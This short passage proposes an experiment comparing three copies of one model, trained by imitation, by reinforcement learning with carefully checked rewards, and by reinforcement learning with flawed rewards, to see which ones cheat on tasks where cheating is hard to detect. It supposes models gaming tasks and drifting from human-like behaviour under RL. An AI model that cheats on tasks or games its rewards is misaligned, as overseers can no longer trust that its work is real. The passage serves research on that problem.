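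An experiment could separate the effects of learning from outcomes and of flawed rewards. Researchers would make three copies of one base model. The first would learn a set of tasks by imitating honest human solutions, the second by RL with rewards checked as thoroughly as possible, and the third by RL with rewards known to be flawed. They would stop training each copy at the same level of skill, then test all three on new tasks where cheating was possible and hard to detect. If only the third copy cheated, better rewards could make learning from experience about as safe as imitation. If the second cheated too, and cheated more the longer its RL continued, RL would be weakening the human-like behavior the model started with, even without obvious flaws in the reward.
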